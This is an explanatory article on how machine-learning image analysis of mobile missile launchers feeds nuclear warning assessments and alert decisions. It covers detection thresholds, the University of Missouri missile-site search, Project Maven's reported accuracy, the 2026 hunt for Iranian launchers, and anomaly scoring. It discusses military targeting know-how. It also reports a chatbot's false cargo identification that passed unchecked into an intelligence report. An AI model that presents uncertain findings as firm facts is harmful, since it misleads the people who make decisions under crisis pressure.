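# How machine-learning intelligence findings can shape nuclear threat assessments and alert levels

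## The path from a satellite image to a nuclear alert

Intelligence agencies use machine learning, software that learns to recognise patterns from examples, to search satellite images for military equipment, judge whether activity at a site is unusual and score signs that a state is preparing for war. Some of this work concerns nuclear forces. Governments decide how ready to keep their own nuclear forces partly on what they believe about a rival's, so image-analysis software can affect nuclear risk even though no weapon depends on it.

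Suppose satellite images of a rival's missile base normally show six mobile launchers, the heavy vehicles that carry, raise and fire ballistic missiles (also called transporter-erector-launchers, or TELs). One morning, image-analysis software reports that all six have left. Relations between the two countries are bad, and the rival has announced no exercise. The government that owns the satellite now has to decide whether to raise the alert level of its own forces. The software's report is a machine finding, meaning a claim about the world that a machine-learning system has produced. The finding may be wrong, or the launchers may have left for a harmless reason.

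Five steps lie between the picture and the alert.

1. Detection: software examines the image and reports what it contains, in this case no launchers where it found six last week.
2. Comparison with normal activity: a program or an analyst sets the new count against the site's pattern of life, the usual rhythm of activity there. The statistical description of that rhythm is the baseline. If the unit drives out every second Tuesday, an empty yard on a Tuesday means little.
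3. Indicator scoring: warning analysts keep lists of indicators, observable events that they have judged to be signs of preparation for attack. Launchers leaving their base is an obvious entry, and a scoring system may give it a numerical weight beside the others.
4. All-source assessment: analysts combine the imagery with intercepted communications, human reports and open sources, and write a judgement of what the rival is doing.
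5. Alert decision: political and military leaders receive the assessment and choose whether to change the readiness of their forces.

Agencies follow this order only loosely. A detection may send a second satellite to the same place, a practice analysts call cueing, and a worried leader may ask for more pictures long after the first assessment. The sequence is still useful for tracing errors, because the finding changes form at every step and can lose some of its original uncertainty each time. It starts as a number that a program assigns to part of an image, then becomes a count, a departure from the baseline, an entry on a list, and finally a sentence in an assessment. A leader who reads that the rival "has moved its missiles into the field" may not know that this statement began as a program's uncertain classification of a few blurred rectangles.

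### Strategic and tactical warning

The finding about the empty base is a form of strategic warning, which is intelligence that an attack may be in preparation, hours to months ahead. Tactical warning is sensor evidence that an attack has already begun, and it leaves leaders minutes to respond. In September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites gave a tactical warning of American missile launches that had not happened, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

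Official usage is less consistent than this. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023), a paper from the US National Intelligence University, finds that American intelligence organisations have used the word "warning" inconsistently over the years. A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the military command in charge of American nuclear forces, defines strategic warning as notification that hostilities "may be imminent", and allows for notice of anything from minutes to days or longer. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) points out that this definition conflates two different concepts. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) also counts the detection of missile launches by radar and satellite as strategic warning.

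It is worth keeping the two kinds of evidence separate because they allow different checks. According to Saltini and colleagues, the US warning system issues an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat. For instance, a satellite detects the heat of the rocket motor, and a radar then tracks the missile. Together, two such sensors can usually establish whether a missile is in flight. With the empty base, a second sensor can establish whether the launchers have gone, but not why. But analysts who work on strategic warning often have time to wait for another satellite pass or look for a training schedule, while Petrov could do neither.

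### Why launchers leave their bases

A missile silo does not move, so an adversary can record its coordinates in peacetime and target it years in advance. To target a mobile launcher, an attacker needs to know where it is now. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour. After one hour it could be anywhere within 40 kilometres of its base, a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres. After two hours the circle covers about 20,000 square kilometres, since the area grows with the square of the time. Roads, bridges and terrain greatly reduce the real search area, but the launcher can still move another 20 kilometres in the roughly half an hour an intercontinental missile takes to arrive.

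*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) identifies mobile launchers and submerged missile submarines as the most survivable parts of a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. According to Stanciuc, China's deterrent relies heavily on enough missiles surviving a first strike to hit back, and Chinese military researchers worry that AI will help American forces detect, track and strike those missiles faster. These fears concern future capabilities. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) notes that the investigation does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones.

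Launchers parked together in a yard are vulnerable because one warhead could destroy several of them. They become hard to hit once they leave. A nuclear force must therefore be able to disperse, which means moving its launchers, bombers or submarines out of their bases, and it must practise doing so. An observer who sees a dispersal has at least three possible explanations: the unit may be on exercise, the rival's government may fear an attack and want its missiles to survive, or the crews may be driving to the places from which they intend to fire.

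In the first hours, all three can look much the same from above, because the same vehicles leave by the same gate and take the same roads. The last two can also happen together. A launcher hidden in a forest for protection may also be ready to fire from there, and the leaders who sent it may not yet have decided whether to use it. In that case, even a perfect picture and count at the base could not show whether the rival intends to fire, because its leaders have not decided.

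### What an alert level changes

An alert level is the state of readiness a country orders its forces to maintain. The American scale, DEFCON, runs from 5 in ordinary peacetime to 1 at maximum readiness. Raising the level triggers preplanned measures, short of launching weapons, that vary by country and level. Commanders may recall people from leave, load weapons onto bombers, keep crews beside their aircraft, spread aircraft over more airfields, send more submarines to sea, or open protected or airborne command posts.

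How much a higher alert level changes a force depends on how ready the force normally is. American land-based missiles are always ready to launch within minutes, so a higher alert level changes little about them. A state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles has to do far more, which gives foreign satellites far more activity to detect. Most alert measures make forces harder to destroy, quicker to fire, or both. The same mix of purposes made the rival's launchers so hard to interpret.

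A government that raises its alert level in response to a rival's military exercise spends money, tires its crews, and may frighten the rival. If it stays at peacetime readiness while the rival prepares to attack, it may lose forces it could have saved. Image-analysis software involves a similar tradeoff between false alarms and missed threats, and engineers make part of that choice long before any crisis.

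### How software arrives at a finding

A launcher detector learns from examples, typically thousands of images in which people have marked the launchers, along with images that contain none. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its output matches the human marks as closely as it can. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) distinguishes traditional machine learning, where engineers choose which features of the data matter, from deep learning, where a network of many computational layers learns complex patterns itself. Deep learning accounts for much of the recent progress in classifying objects in images.

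Missile early warning has instead relied on software that applies explicit rules to identify a launch and its trajectory. According to Mishra and Reiner, planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred programs whose reasoning is transparent and predictable. A deep network is much less transparent and predictable. Its developers can measure how often it errs on test images, but they usually cannot trace an error to a specific rule.

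Given a new image, the trained model assigns a score, often between 0 and 1, to each object or patch of ground. A score of 0.8 means that the patch resembles the launchers in the training images more than a patch with 0.6 does. It can be read as an 80% chance of a launcher only if someone has checked the scores against the truth and found that about 80% of patches with that score contain launchers. People then choose a threshold, and the software reports everything above it.

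A false positive is a report of something that is not there or not happening, and a miss is a failure to report something that is. Imagine an area with ten launchers and thirty fuel trucks of similar length. With the threshold at 0.5, the model might report nine of the launchers and eight of the trucks as launchers. At 0.9, it might report six launchers and one truck. The higher threshold removes seven false positives but adds three misses. A better model or a sharper image can reduce both errors, but moving the threshold reduces one while increasing the other.

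In the case of the empty base, misses can cause a false positive. If snow or camouflage netting covers the six launchers and the model fails to recognise them, the next program in the chain compares the model's count of zero with the usual six and reports a departure. A stricter threshold for recognising launchers makes this mistake more likely, although it sounds like the cautious choice.

Warning organisations had to weigh false alarms against missed missiles long before machine learning. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction, as quoted by Hayes, defines a "false report" as one for an event that did not occur or did not meet the reporting criteria, and a "mission failure" as a missile that operators should have reported but did not. It treats the rate of false reports as adjustable but accepts that the potential for them "can never be eliminated". Commanders who face short-range missiles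 in a regional war have chosen speed and tolerate more false reports, while warning of an attack on North America has to be unambiguous. In both settings, people who knew what the warning was for decided which error was worse. By contrast, an engineer who tunes a launcher detector for routine searches, expecting an analyst to check every hit, may not have considered a nuclear crisis.

### Influence from outside nuclear command

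Shanahan's argument centres on that gap between the people who build a tool and the decisions it ends up serving. He is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for computer vision in military imagery. He worries more about what reaches leaders before they decide anything than about whether a machine might one day order a launch, which has been the focus of public debate. He regards the danger of a machine-ordered launch as well understood and fairly easy to prohibit.

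He argues that the decision to use a nuclear weapon is meant to come at the end of a long process that draws on many systems. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and a far larger number of ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed into them or could do so. AI is spreading through these ordinary systems, and he calls its indirect integration "all but certain". An error in one system can pass to others, and people under stress and time pressure tend to trust machines too much, which is known as automation bias. These risks apply to any military use of AI, but he adds that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI is shaping their picture of events, in which case they will not think to ask about its error rate.

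The article presents this as reasoning about risk and cites no case in which a machine finding changed an alert level. Shanahan also concedes that some of the effects may hardly differ from those of the years before AI, and that better detection and tracking could steady a crisis by giving leaders a more accurate picture. The argument depends only on leaders losing track of where a claim came from, since they can discount a source only if they know about it. It would hold even if software were no worse than human analysts, who also misread photographs. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add the psychological concern that current systems can amplify human blind spots and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis.

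An incident from spring 2026 comes close to what Shanahan describes, though it involved a chatbot and a ship instead of an image model and a missile base. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after a report that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, a summary of the CNN story, a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the analyst using it then used AI again to put the result into the standard format of an intelligence report, which readers were used to trusting. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked into the report's origin and found the error. The account rests on unnamed sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was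 carrying. The incident concerned a boarding operation rather than a nuclear alert, but it shows how far a false claim in a familiar format can get before anyone checks its source.

Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy organisation, told the New York Times in November 2026 that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will from now on shape everything a leader relies on to decide whether to launch. This paraphrase is based on the French version of his remarks in La Nouvelle Tribune.

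American officials say they want AI to help inside nuclear command and that people will keep control. In a 2025 statement to Congress, which Mishra and Reiner quote, Strategic Command said it expects AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions on nuclear use. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

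Outside experts disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear systems. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that integration of cutting-edge AI was under way. They inferred this from public statements and contracts, since much of the subject is secret. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, treats integration as a fact. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner include a program called Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 sensors for the command that defends North American airspace. By that definition, AI entered these systems some time ago.

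There is less doubt about the neighbouring systems. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, analysts interviewed by War on the Rocks (2026), say that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. A report about six missing launchers would come from intelligence analysis. On paper, Strategic Command's promise covers such a report, because it applies to "informing" the President as well as carrying out his orders. But read literally, the promise counts an analyst who looks at a machine finding and passes it on as a human in the loop, even if the President never learns that software produced the finding.

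## Finding mobile launchers in images

Counting launchers in a known yard is easier than finding them after they leave. In the yard, analysts know where the launchers normally park and can compare new images with old ones. Once the launchers have driven away, analysts may have to search thousands of square kilometres for a handful of vehicles. Both tasks rely on object detection, in which a program marks the places in an image where a certain kind of object seems to be and gives each place a score.

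### From image to candidate list

A satellite image may measure tens of thousands of pixels on each side, far more than a detection network normally processes at once. The program therefore cuts the image into small squares, called tiles, which the network processes separately. Neighbouring tiles overlap so that a launcher cut in half at the edge of one tile, where it may be unrecognisable, appears whole in the next.

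The simplest networks give each tile a single score for whether it contains the object. More complex detectors draw a box around each possible object and score each box, which lets them count vehicles parked side by side. The program discards any tile or box that scores below the threshold. Because the tiles overlap, one launcher can produce several hits, so the program then merges hits that lie close together into one candidate. An analyst receives the candidates, often ranked with the strongest first, examines each one and its surroundings, and accepts or rejects it.

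Engineers describe the errors of such a system with two numbers. Recall is the share of real launchers that the software reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct.

recall = launchers reported ÷ all launchers present

precision = launchers reported ÷ all reports

Suppose a region contains 20 launchers and several thousand trucks of about the same size. The invented figures below show what a detector might report at three thresholds.

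| Threshold | Launchers reported | Launchers missed | Trucks reported as launchers | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 2 | 342 | 90% | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 finds four more launchers but adds 56 false positives. Lowering it again to 0.5 finds only two more launchers and adds another 278 false positives. If an analyst needs a minute for each report, reviewing them all takes 20 minutes at 0.9 and six hours at 0.5.

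Perfect recall or perfect precision is easy to achieve alone. A program would have 100% recall if it reported every vehicle in the region, and 100% precision if it reported only the clearest launcher. Precision also depends on how rare launchers are in the area searched, so a figure measured in one place may not hold in another.

### The Missouri search for missile sites

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) documents every stage of an experimental search for anti-aircraft missile bases in about 88,600 square kilometres of southeastern China. The University of Missouri team used commercial satellite images in which one pixel covers about one metre of ground.

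The researchers had only 94 images of Chinese missile sites to train on, all from outside the search area. For each one, they added four images of nearby ground without a site. They expanded the 94 site images to nearly 900,000 by mirroring each one, shifting it in eight directions and rotating it in steps of five degrees. They also started from a network already trained to recognise everyday objects in 1.2 million photographs, so it needed to learn only what was particular to missile sites.

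The program divided the search area into 19.7 million overlapping squares, each 256 metres on a side. The team set the threshold at 0.99 because they expected 0.5 to give reviewers too many false positives. About 9,300 squares passed, and merging reduced them to 2,079 candidate places, which included 15 of the area's 16 missile sites. The software alone therefore had a recall of 94% and a precision of 0.7%.

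Human reviewers removed nearly all of the false candidates. Four people who had never analysed satellite images went through the whole list in an average of 42 minutes, or about 1.2 seconds per candidate. Their final answers had an average recall of 86% and a precision of 95%. Three students with several hundred hours of experience searched the area by eye. They took about 60 hours on average and scored almost the same, with a recall of 85% and a precision of 95%. After adjusting for a small difference in the area covered, Marcum and colleagues estimated that the method cut human time by a factor of 81. This estimate excludes about 13 hours of computing, which needed no supervision.

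The experiment also shows how both software and human reviewers can miss real sites. The network gave the sixteenth site a score of 0.99999, but no neighbouring square passed the threshold, so the merging program discarded the hit as a stray before any person could see it. One novice reviewer rejected four real sites that the software had correctly shown. Two reviewers with more experience accepted all 15 real sites and no false ones, so the value of the human check depended heavily on who did it.

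Laboratory tests greatly overestimated the number of false positives in the search. At the chosen threshold, the network had mistaken 1.6% of the test images without missile sites for sites. The same rate across 19.7 million squares would have produced about 315,000 false hits, more than thirty times the total number of hits in the search. The test rate was based on only 376 images, so it represents about six mistakes. Those images also came from ground close to missile sites, which may look more like a site than ordinary farmland does. A test set of easy images could have the opposite effect and make a detector look far better than it will prove in use.

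### Why a vehicle is harder to find than a site

The missile sites in the Missouri study were up to about 250 metres across, typically with four to six launch pads arranged in a ring and joined by roads. At one metre per pixel, a square 250 metres across contains about 60,000 pixels, while a launcher 20 metres long and 3 metres wide covers only 60. In sharper commercial images, with pixels of about 30 centimetres, the launcher still covers fewer than 700. Curt Davis, who co-wrote the study, told the journalist Jeremy Hsu that it was "an open question" how well such networks would work on mobile launchers and other small military equipment, particularly over large areas.

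*Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks* (2018) compared several detectors on large satellite images. Their scores for locating vehicles ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 in mean average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect result. Performance therefore depended heavily on the choice of detector. The paper also found it effective to run two detectors at different scales when the objects differ greatly in size, such as aeroplanes and airports. Detection networks have improved since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what a military system can do in 2026.

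Searchers also have plenty of time to find a fixed site. Because concrete pads stay in place, the Missouri team could use any clear archived image and spend thirteen hours on computing. A mobile launcher may have moved by then. Modern hardware would need far less time, but faster computing can't make up for the lack of a recent image of the right road.

The same permanence means that finding a missile site does not establish whether any launchers are there. Marcum and colleagues included inactive sites in their training images because crews routinely move launchers between sites, take them on exercises or put them in nearby buildings. Their network learned to recognise the layout of the ground, so it would give even an empty site a high score. That is correct for mapping air defences, but it does not help analysts decide whether six launchers have left a missile base.

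Vehicles are small in images, but their surroundings can help to identify them. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, combined separate detections of a site's component objects to find the whole site. A launcher search could use the same idea, since a long vehicle beside a command truck and a fuel truck is a stronger candidate than one on its own. This helps most at bases and prepared positions, and much less with a single launcher parked under trees.

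### Lookalikes, cover and weather

Many heavy trucks have roughly the same outline as a launcher from above. SpaceWar's *US spies teach computers to hunt for enemy missile launchers* (2016) notes that launchers are especially hard to identify when their owners disguise them as semi-trailer trucks or shipping containers. The difference between a disguised launcher and a container truck may be only a few pixels at the back of the vehicle, or may not be visible at all, and purpose-built decoys make identification even harder.

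Garages, tunnels and forests hide launchers altogether. Engineers normally measure a detector's recall, the share of launchers it finds, against launchers that people have marked in test images. A detector with 90% recall therefore finds nine out of ten launchers that a person could see in the picture. If half of a rival's launchers are in tunnels, it finds at most 45% of the force.

Cloud blocks ordinary photographs from space. Radar satellites work through cloud and at night because they send out microwave pulses and form an image from the echoes. In these images, metal edges and corners appear as clusters of bright spots, and the pattern changes with the satellite's viewing direction. Radar images look so different from photographs that a network trained on photographs also needs training on radar examples.

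Research on recognising military vehicles by radar goes back to the 1990s and the MSTAR data set, which contains aerial radar images of 15 classes of small targets, including tanks and armoured personnel carriers. Marcum and colleagues mention a later system that classified the MSTAR images with 96% accuracy. Classifying a vehicle in a prepared image is easier than finding one in a radar image of a whole province, where buildings, fences and farm machinery also return bright echoes.

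Unfamiliar terrain is another source of error. A network trained on launchers parked on pale desert may have learned to rely partly on the contrast between a dark vehicle and light ground, and it can fail on a wet forest road. The Missouri results are consistent with this sensitivity to location. The team's worldwide network, trained on more than 2,000 sites from Egypt to Russia, was about 96% accurate in tests, while the Chinese network reached 98% with less than a twentieth of the examples. The team attributes the difference largely to Chinese sites resembling one another more, and suggests building separate detectors for each region or country. However, the team tested each network on images from its own collection, so the Chinese network's test was also easier, and the result doesn't show how accurate that network would be in Iran or North Korea.

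### Real and synthetic training images

Launchers are rare, and their owners hide them, so there are few images to train models on. An agency may have thousands of images of a common launcher at its home base in summer and almost none of a new type in snow. Collecting and labelling images is also expensive. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling images for this kind of training, according to a news report reproduced on its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

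The rotated and shifted copies in the Missouri study are one easy remedy. They train a network to recognize a missile site whichever way it faces. But all 900,000 copies showed the same 94 places, in the same light and season.

Engineers can also make synthetic images. They build a three-dimensional model of a launcher and have a computer draw it on many backgrounds, from many angles and in different light. Nobody has to mark the images by hand, because the engineers already know where each launcher is. They can show the launcher in snow, half under a net or beside a row of fuel trucks, and can produce ten thousand views of a vehicle that satellites have photographed five times. NGA lists "synthetic learning and labeling" among the techniques it is exploring.

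Training on computer-generated images depends on how well the engineers know the vehicle and its surroundings. If they guess wrongly how a crew drapes its netting, the network learns to recognise the wrong thing. It may also learn artifacts of the drawing program, such as edges that are too clean, and score real launchers lower because real pictures are blurred. If nobody outside the rival's army has seen a launcher, the engineers can only guess what it looks like when they add it to the training set.

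Synthetic images are least useful for measuring errors. A test on them shows how often the detector confuses a launcher with objects that engineers thought to include, but not how often a real province contains something they didn't think of, such as a grain trailer that resembles a missile canister. To estimate false positives in real use, someone still has to run the detector on real images of the relevant region and check its detections.

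### American programmes since 2016

The United States has worked on finding mobile launchers in images for at least ten years. In April 2016 SpaceWar, relaying a Defense One report, described a new $10 million intelligence project to detect mobile launchers in satellite and aircraft images and alert human analysts. The month before, North Korea had fired two Nodong missiles from mobile launchers, and the Pentagon had little warning. The project's purpose was therefore close to strategic warning from the start.

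Reuters reported in June 2018 that the Pentagon was increasing spending on secret research into AI that could help anticipate the launch of a nuclear-capable missile and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. The Trump administration had proposed more than tripling the budget of one such programme, to $83 million. Public information about these projects covers only their aims and some of their budgets, so we can't judge from it whether they worked.

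The much better known Project Maven began in 2017 as a narrow attempt to help analysts who had been searching drone video frame by frame. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it now scans satellite feeds for troop movements and targets, combines them with other intelligence and offers commanders options for a strike.

The name Maven now covers two connected systems. NGA Maven is the image-analysis part, which NGA took over in January 2023. Its detections feed into other military software, including the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform built by Palantir. According to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*, the Pentagon said in a March 2026 memo that Maven would become a "program of record", an established programme with its own budget line, by the end of fiscal year 2026. NGA Maven already had that status.

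In May 2025, NGA's then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users working through more than 35 military tools, over four times as many users as in March 2024 (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). He also spoke of "millions of detects" a day.

At that volume, people cannot check every hit. At 1.2 seconds per candidate, the Missouri novices would need about two weeks of nonstop work to check a million. Even with a precision of 99%, a million detections would include 10,000 false ones. According to Whitworth, the agency also uses AI to help sift the detections. Software can therefore discard a real launcher after it has been detected but before a person sees it, just as the merging program in Missouri discarded a real missile site.

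American officials have said much more about Maven's speed than about its accuracy. Whitworth said the best measure of the year's progress was how quickly the models produced a result, and that this time had fallen by 80%. He also said that NGA had begun to accredit image-analysis models against common standards and had approved two so far. NGA says that Maven has helped improve its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but it gives no figures and doesn't say which objects or tests the claim is based on.

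In early 2024, Bloomberg published less favorable results from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, one of Maven's main users. Soldiers there correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. These rates resemble recall, and do not include how many other vehicles the software mistook for tanks. They are more than two years old, and the models have changed since. But tanks are common and there are plenty of training images of them, so there was little reason in 2024 to expect better results on a rare launcher in winter.

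Measuring the software's current error rate would require someone to compare its reports with what was on the ground. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on protecting civilians, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk with military AI in general is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without such checks, he said, nobody can tell whether the tools are making things better or worse.

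### The search for Iranian launchers in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and destroying mobile missile launchers was one of their main aims. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but it carries its ballistic missiles on the same sort of vehicle that nuclear-armed states use, so the campaign is a useful real-world case of hunting for such launchers.

Ynetnews' *Game-changer partnership*, from March, describes how Iran kept many of its launchers in mountain caves with several entrances, some of them camouflaged. A launcher would drive out to a levelled patch of ground, raise its missile and fire. This could take only minutes with solid fuel, but liquid-fuelled missiles needed several dozen minutes of fuelling in the open. Israeli drones waited within firing range, and satellites and other sensors helped to identify launchers as they emerged. Watching the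 places where launchers are likely to appear is a narrower search than scanning a whole country.

The most specific public claim about AI in the search for mobile launchers concerns SkEye, an Israeli drone system that watches up to 80 square kilometres at a time. According to Ynetnews' *The bots struck at dawn*, it automatically detects events such as preparations for a missile launch as they begin. An executive at Elbit Systems, which makes SkEye, said it had saved lives and produced valuable intelligence. This praise is weak evidence because it comes from the manufacturer, and it includes no count of launchers found or missed.

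American claims are broader. O'Connor writes that the Maven Smart System helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Those targets included leaders, buildings and military sites of every kind. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, credited "advanced AI tools" with helping leaders make faster and smarter decisions. Newsmax reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on Maven's performance. The American claims make it reasonable to believe that AI helped process the imagery, but the number of launchers it found is not public.

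The total number of launchers the campaign destroyed, by any means, is also disputed. President Trump said that very few of Iran's rocket launchers were left. But according to Kurdistan24, CNN reported in early April that US intelligence believed about half were still intact. The Pentagon's spokesman called that report "completely wrong", and the White House pointed out that Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by 90%.

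The last two figures are easier to reconcile than they appear. Kurdistan24 notes that some of the surviving launchers may have been trapped behind collapsed tunnel entrances, intact but unable to fire. Iran may also have been saving its missiles. A fall in the number of attacks shows that the campaign had some effect on Iran's ability or willingness to fire, but not how many launchers the searchers found.

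CNN's estimate is somewhat credible because it contradicted the government's public position. But it is a leaked judgement by American intelligence agencies, not an independent count, and the agencies doubted their own evidence. The Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence* summarises a New York Times report of 3 April that Iran was using dummy launchers and that analysts did not know how many of the apparent launchers hit were real. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* reports that Iranian crews were also repairing underground sites, sometimes within hours of a strike.

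Because of these uncertainties, nobody can calculate the search's accuracy from the strike totals. Recall depends on how many launchers Iran had, which outsiders can only estimate. To calculate precision, they would need to know which of the objects hit were launchers, and the dummies make that hard to determine. The problem remained in November, when US officials told reporters it was difficult to track exactly how many missiles Iran possessed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*.

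The searchers in Iran also had advantages they would lack when watching a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime. Their drones could circle for hours near a suspected cave, and each missile launch revealed where at least one launcher had been. A government watching Russian or Chinese launchers before a war depends much more on satellites. Satellites in low orbit pass over a given base for a few minutes at a time, and launcher crews can often predict when.

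## Judging whether activity is unusual

To judge whether an empty yard is significant, an analyst needs to know how often it is empty. On the night Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher in California, saw a traffic jam on Google Maps on the road from the Russian city of Belgorod to the border. Photonics Focus' *Satellite warriors* recounts that it was nearly 3:30 in the morning there, when that road is normally clear. The same jam at five in the afternoon would have told him very little. Radar images had already shown Lewis armoured vehicles lining up nearby, and he concluded that the invasion was starting. By five o'clock that morning, Vladimir Putin had announced it.

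Intelligence agencies make this kind of comparison every day. Warning relies on it, and Whitworth said in *Transforming Terrain*, a public Council on Foreign Relations interview from late 2024, that warning takes most of NGA's time. His daily meeting with analysts always began with the same graphic, which covered what they knew and did not know about a possible escalation to nuclear weapons.

### From counts to an anomaly score

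Judging whether activity is unusual starts with a log for each site, which lists the date and time of every image, the satellite that took it and the number of vehicles the detector found. Images spoiled by cloud need a separate mark, because if the program records them as zero vehicles, a week of bad weather looks as if a whole unit has left.

Totals can be useful even when the individual detections are poor. Van Etten (2024), in *Vehicle Vectors and Traffic Patterns from Planet Imagery*, tested a car detector on images from Planet, the satellite company he works for. On parked cars in sharp images, it scored only 0.39 on F1, a measure of precision and recall on which a perfect score is 1. Yet its total was within 3% of the true number, because false positives and misses almost cancelled out. In coarser images, which cover the world's land nearly every day, totals for moving vehicles were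 within 15%. Van Etten applied the moving-vehicle detector to images of central Khartoum covering two and a half months of 2023. The daily count changed noticeably in mid-April, when civil war broke out in the city.

The errors cancel only while they stay in proportion, and snow or netting can change that proportion. A missile base also has far fewer vehicles than a city, so missing one launcher out of six lowers the count by 17%.

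A program then compares the new count with the usual one and divides the difference by the amount the count normally varies. The result is an anomaly score.

anomaly score = (today's count − usual count) ÷ usual variation

Suppose a base usually has about 20 trucks in the open on a summer day, give or take 4. A count of 32 scores 3. In winter the usual figure is 10, give or take 2, so a count of 18 scores 4. Eighteen trucks in January are therefore more unusual than 32 in July, but a baseline that combined the seasons would rank the July count as more unusual.

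The weather also changes the images themselves. *Adaptive Block-Based Change-Point Detection for Sparse Spatially Clustered Data* (2025), a statistical study of construction at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, found that both the average brightness of the ground and its variation followed the seasons, and attributes this to ground temperature. Programs that monitor vegetation handle such cycles by fitting repeating curves with periods of a year, half a year and four months, according to *SHAZAM* (2025). Military sites have other cycles, such as weekends, exercises and the arrival of new conscripts. An annual exercise is the hardest of these to learn, because five years of images contain only five examples.

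Finally, someone has to choose the score above which the software flags activity as unusual. To set a threshold that only 1% of normal days exceed, engineers need to know how the most unusual 1% of normal days score. Weekly imaging gives them 52 examples a year, which may include only one of those days or none. Splitting the year into seasons leaves 13 examples for each. Engineers therefore usually have to assume a mathematical curve for the scores they haven't observed, and real bases may have unusual days more often than that curve predicts.

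### What each method can miss

A count model is easy to check because an analyst can look up the old counts and repeat the division. But it misses anything it does not count. For example, if six launchers stay in the yard while crews load missiles onto them, the score stays at zero.

Change detection compares two images and marks where they differ, so it can find things nobody thought to count. In August 2021, analysts writing for the blog Arms Control Wonk (2021) used it on radar images of a test site for Skyfall, a Russian nuclear-powered cruise missile. The software highlighted the areas of greatest change, which helped them identify a new shelter. They also saw what were probably vehicles and containers beside the launch pad. The last ordinary photograph of the site was from June, so they could say only that these things had appeared since then. The method cannot detect launchers that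 drive out and return between two images.

In a busy yard, something changes every day, and shadows move too. *Remote Sensing Change Detection via Weak Temporal Supervision* (2026) ran several detectors over large areas of France and found that many of the changes flagged by existing detectors were only shadows or slightly misaligned buildings. The paper's own model raised fewer false alarms on satellite images but was more likely to miss real changes.

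Learned anomaly detectors predict what the next image should look like. Their developers train them mostly on ordinary images because real anomalies are too rare to supply enough labelled examples (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *AnomalyCD*). The detector in *Anomaly detection in satellite imagery through temporal inpainting* (Rouet-Leduc and Hulbert, 2025) takes four images from roughly the past month and predicts a hidden part of the newest one. The anomaly score rises with the gap between the prediction and the real image.

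Rouet-Leduc and Hulbert first tested the method on artificial changes, scoring it on a scale where 1 means it perfectly separates changed from unchanged ground and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It averaged 0.95, against 0.80 for a simple comparison with the median of earlier images. They then applied it to a site in Turkey where the 2023 earthquake had torn open the ground. Its score rose from below 0.15 before the earthquake to 0.89 after. The simple comparison also peaked after the earthquake, at 0.71, but had already reached 0.42 on earlier, uneventful dates.

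These results would not carry over directly to a missile base. Each pixel covered 10 metres, so a launcher would be only two pixels long. The detector also compares the ground with its recent past. If the launchers leave and stay away, after about a month all the input images show an empty yard, and the model predicts an empty yard. Rouet-Leduc and Hulbert had to set the threshold by trial and error, because they had no model of how large the prediction errors are when nothing has changed.

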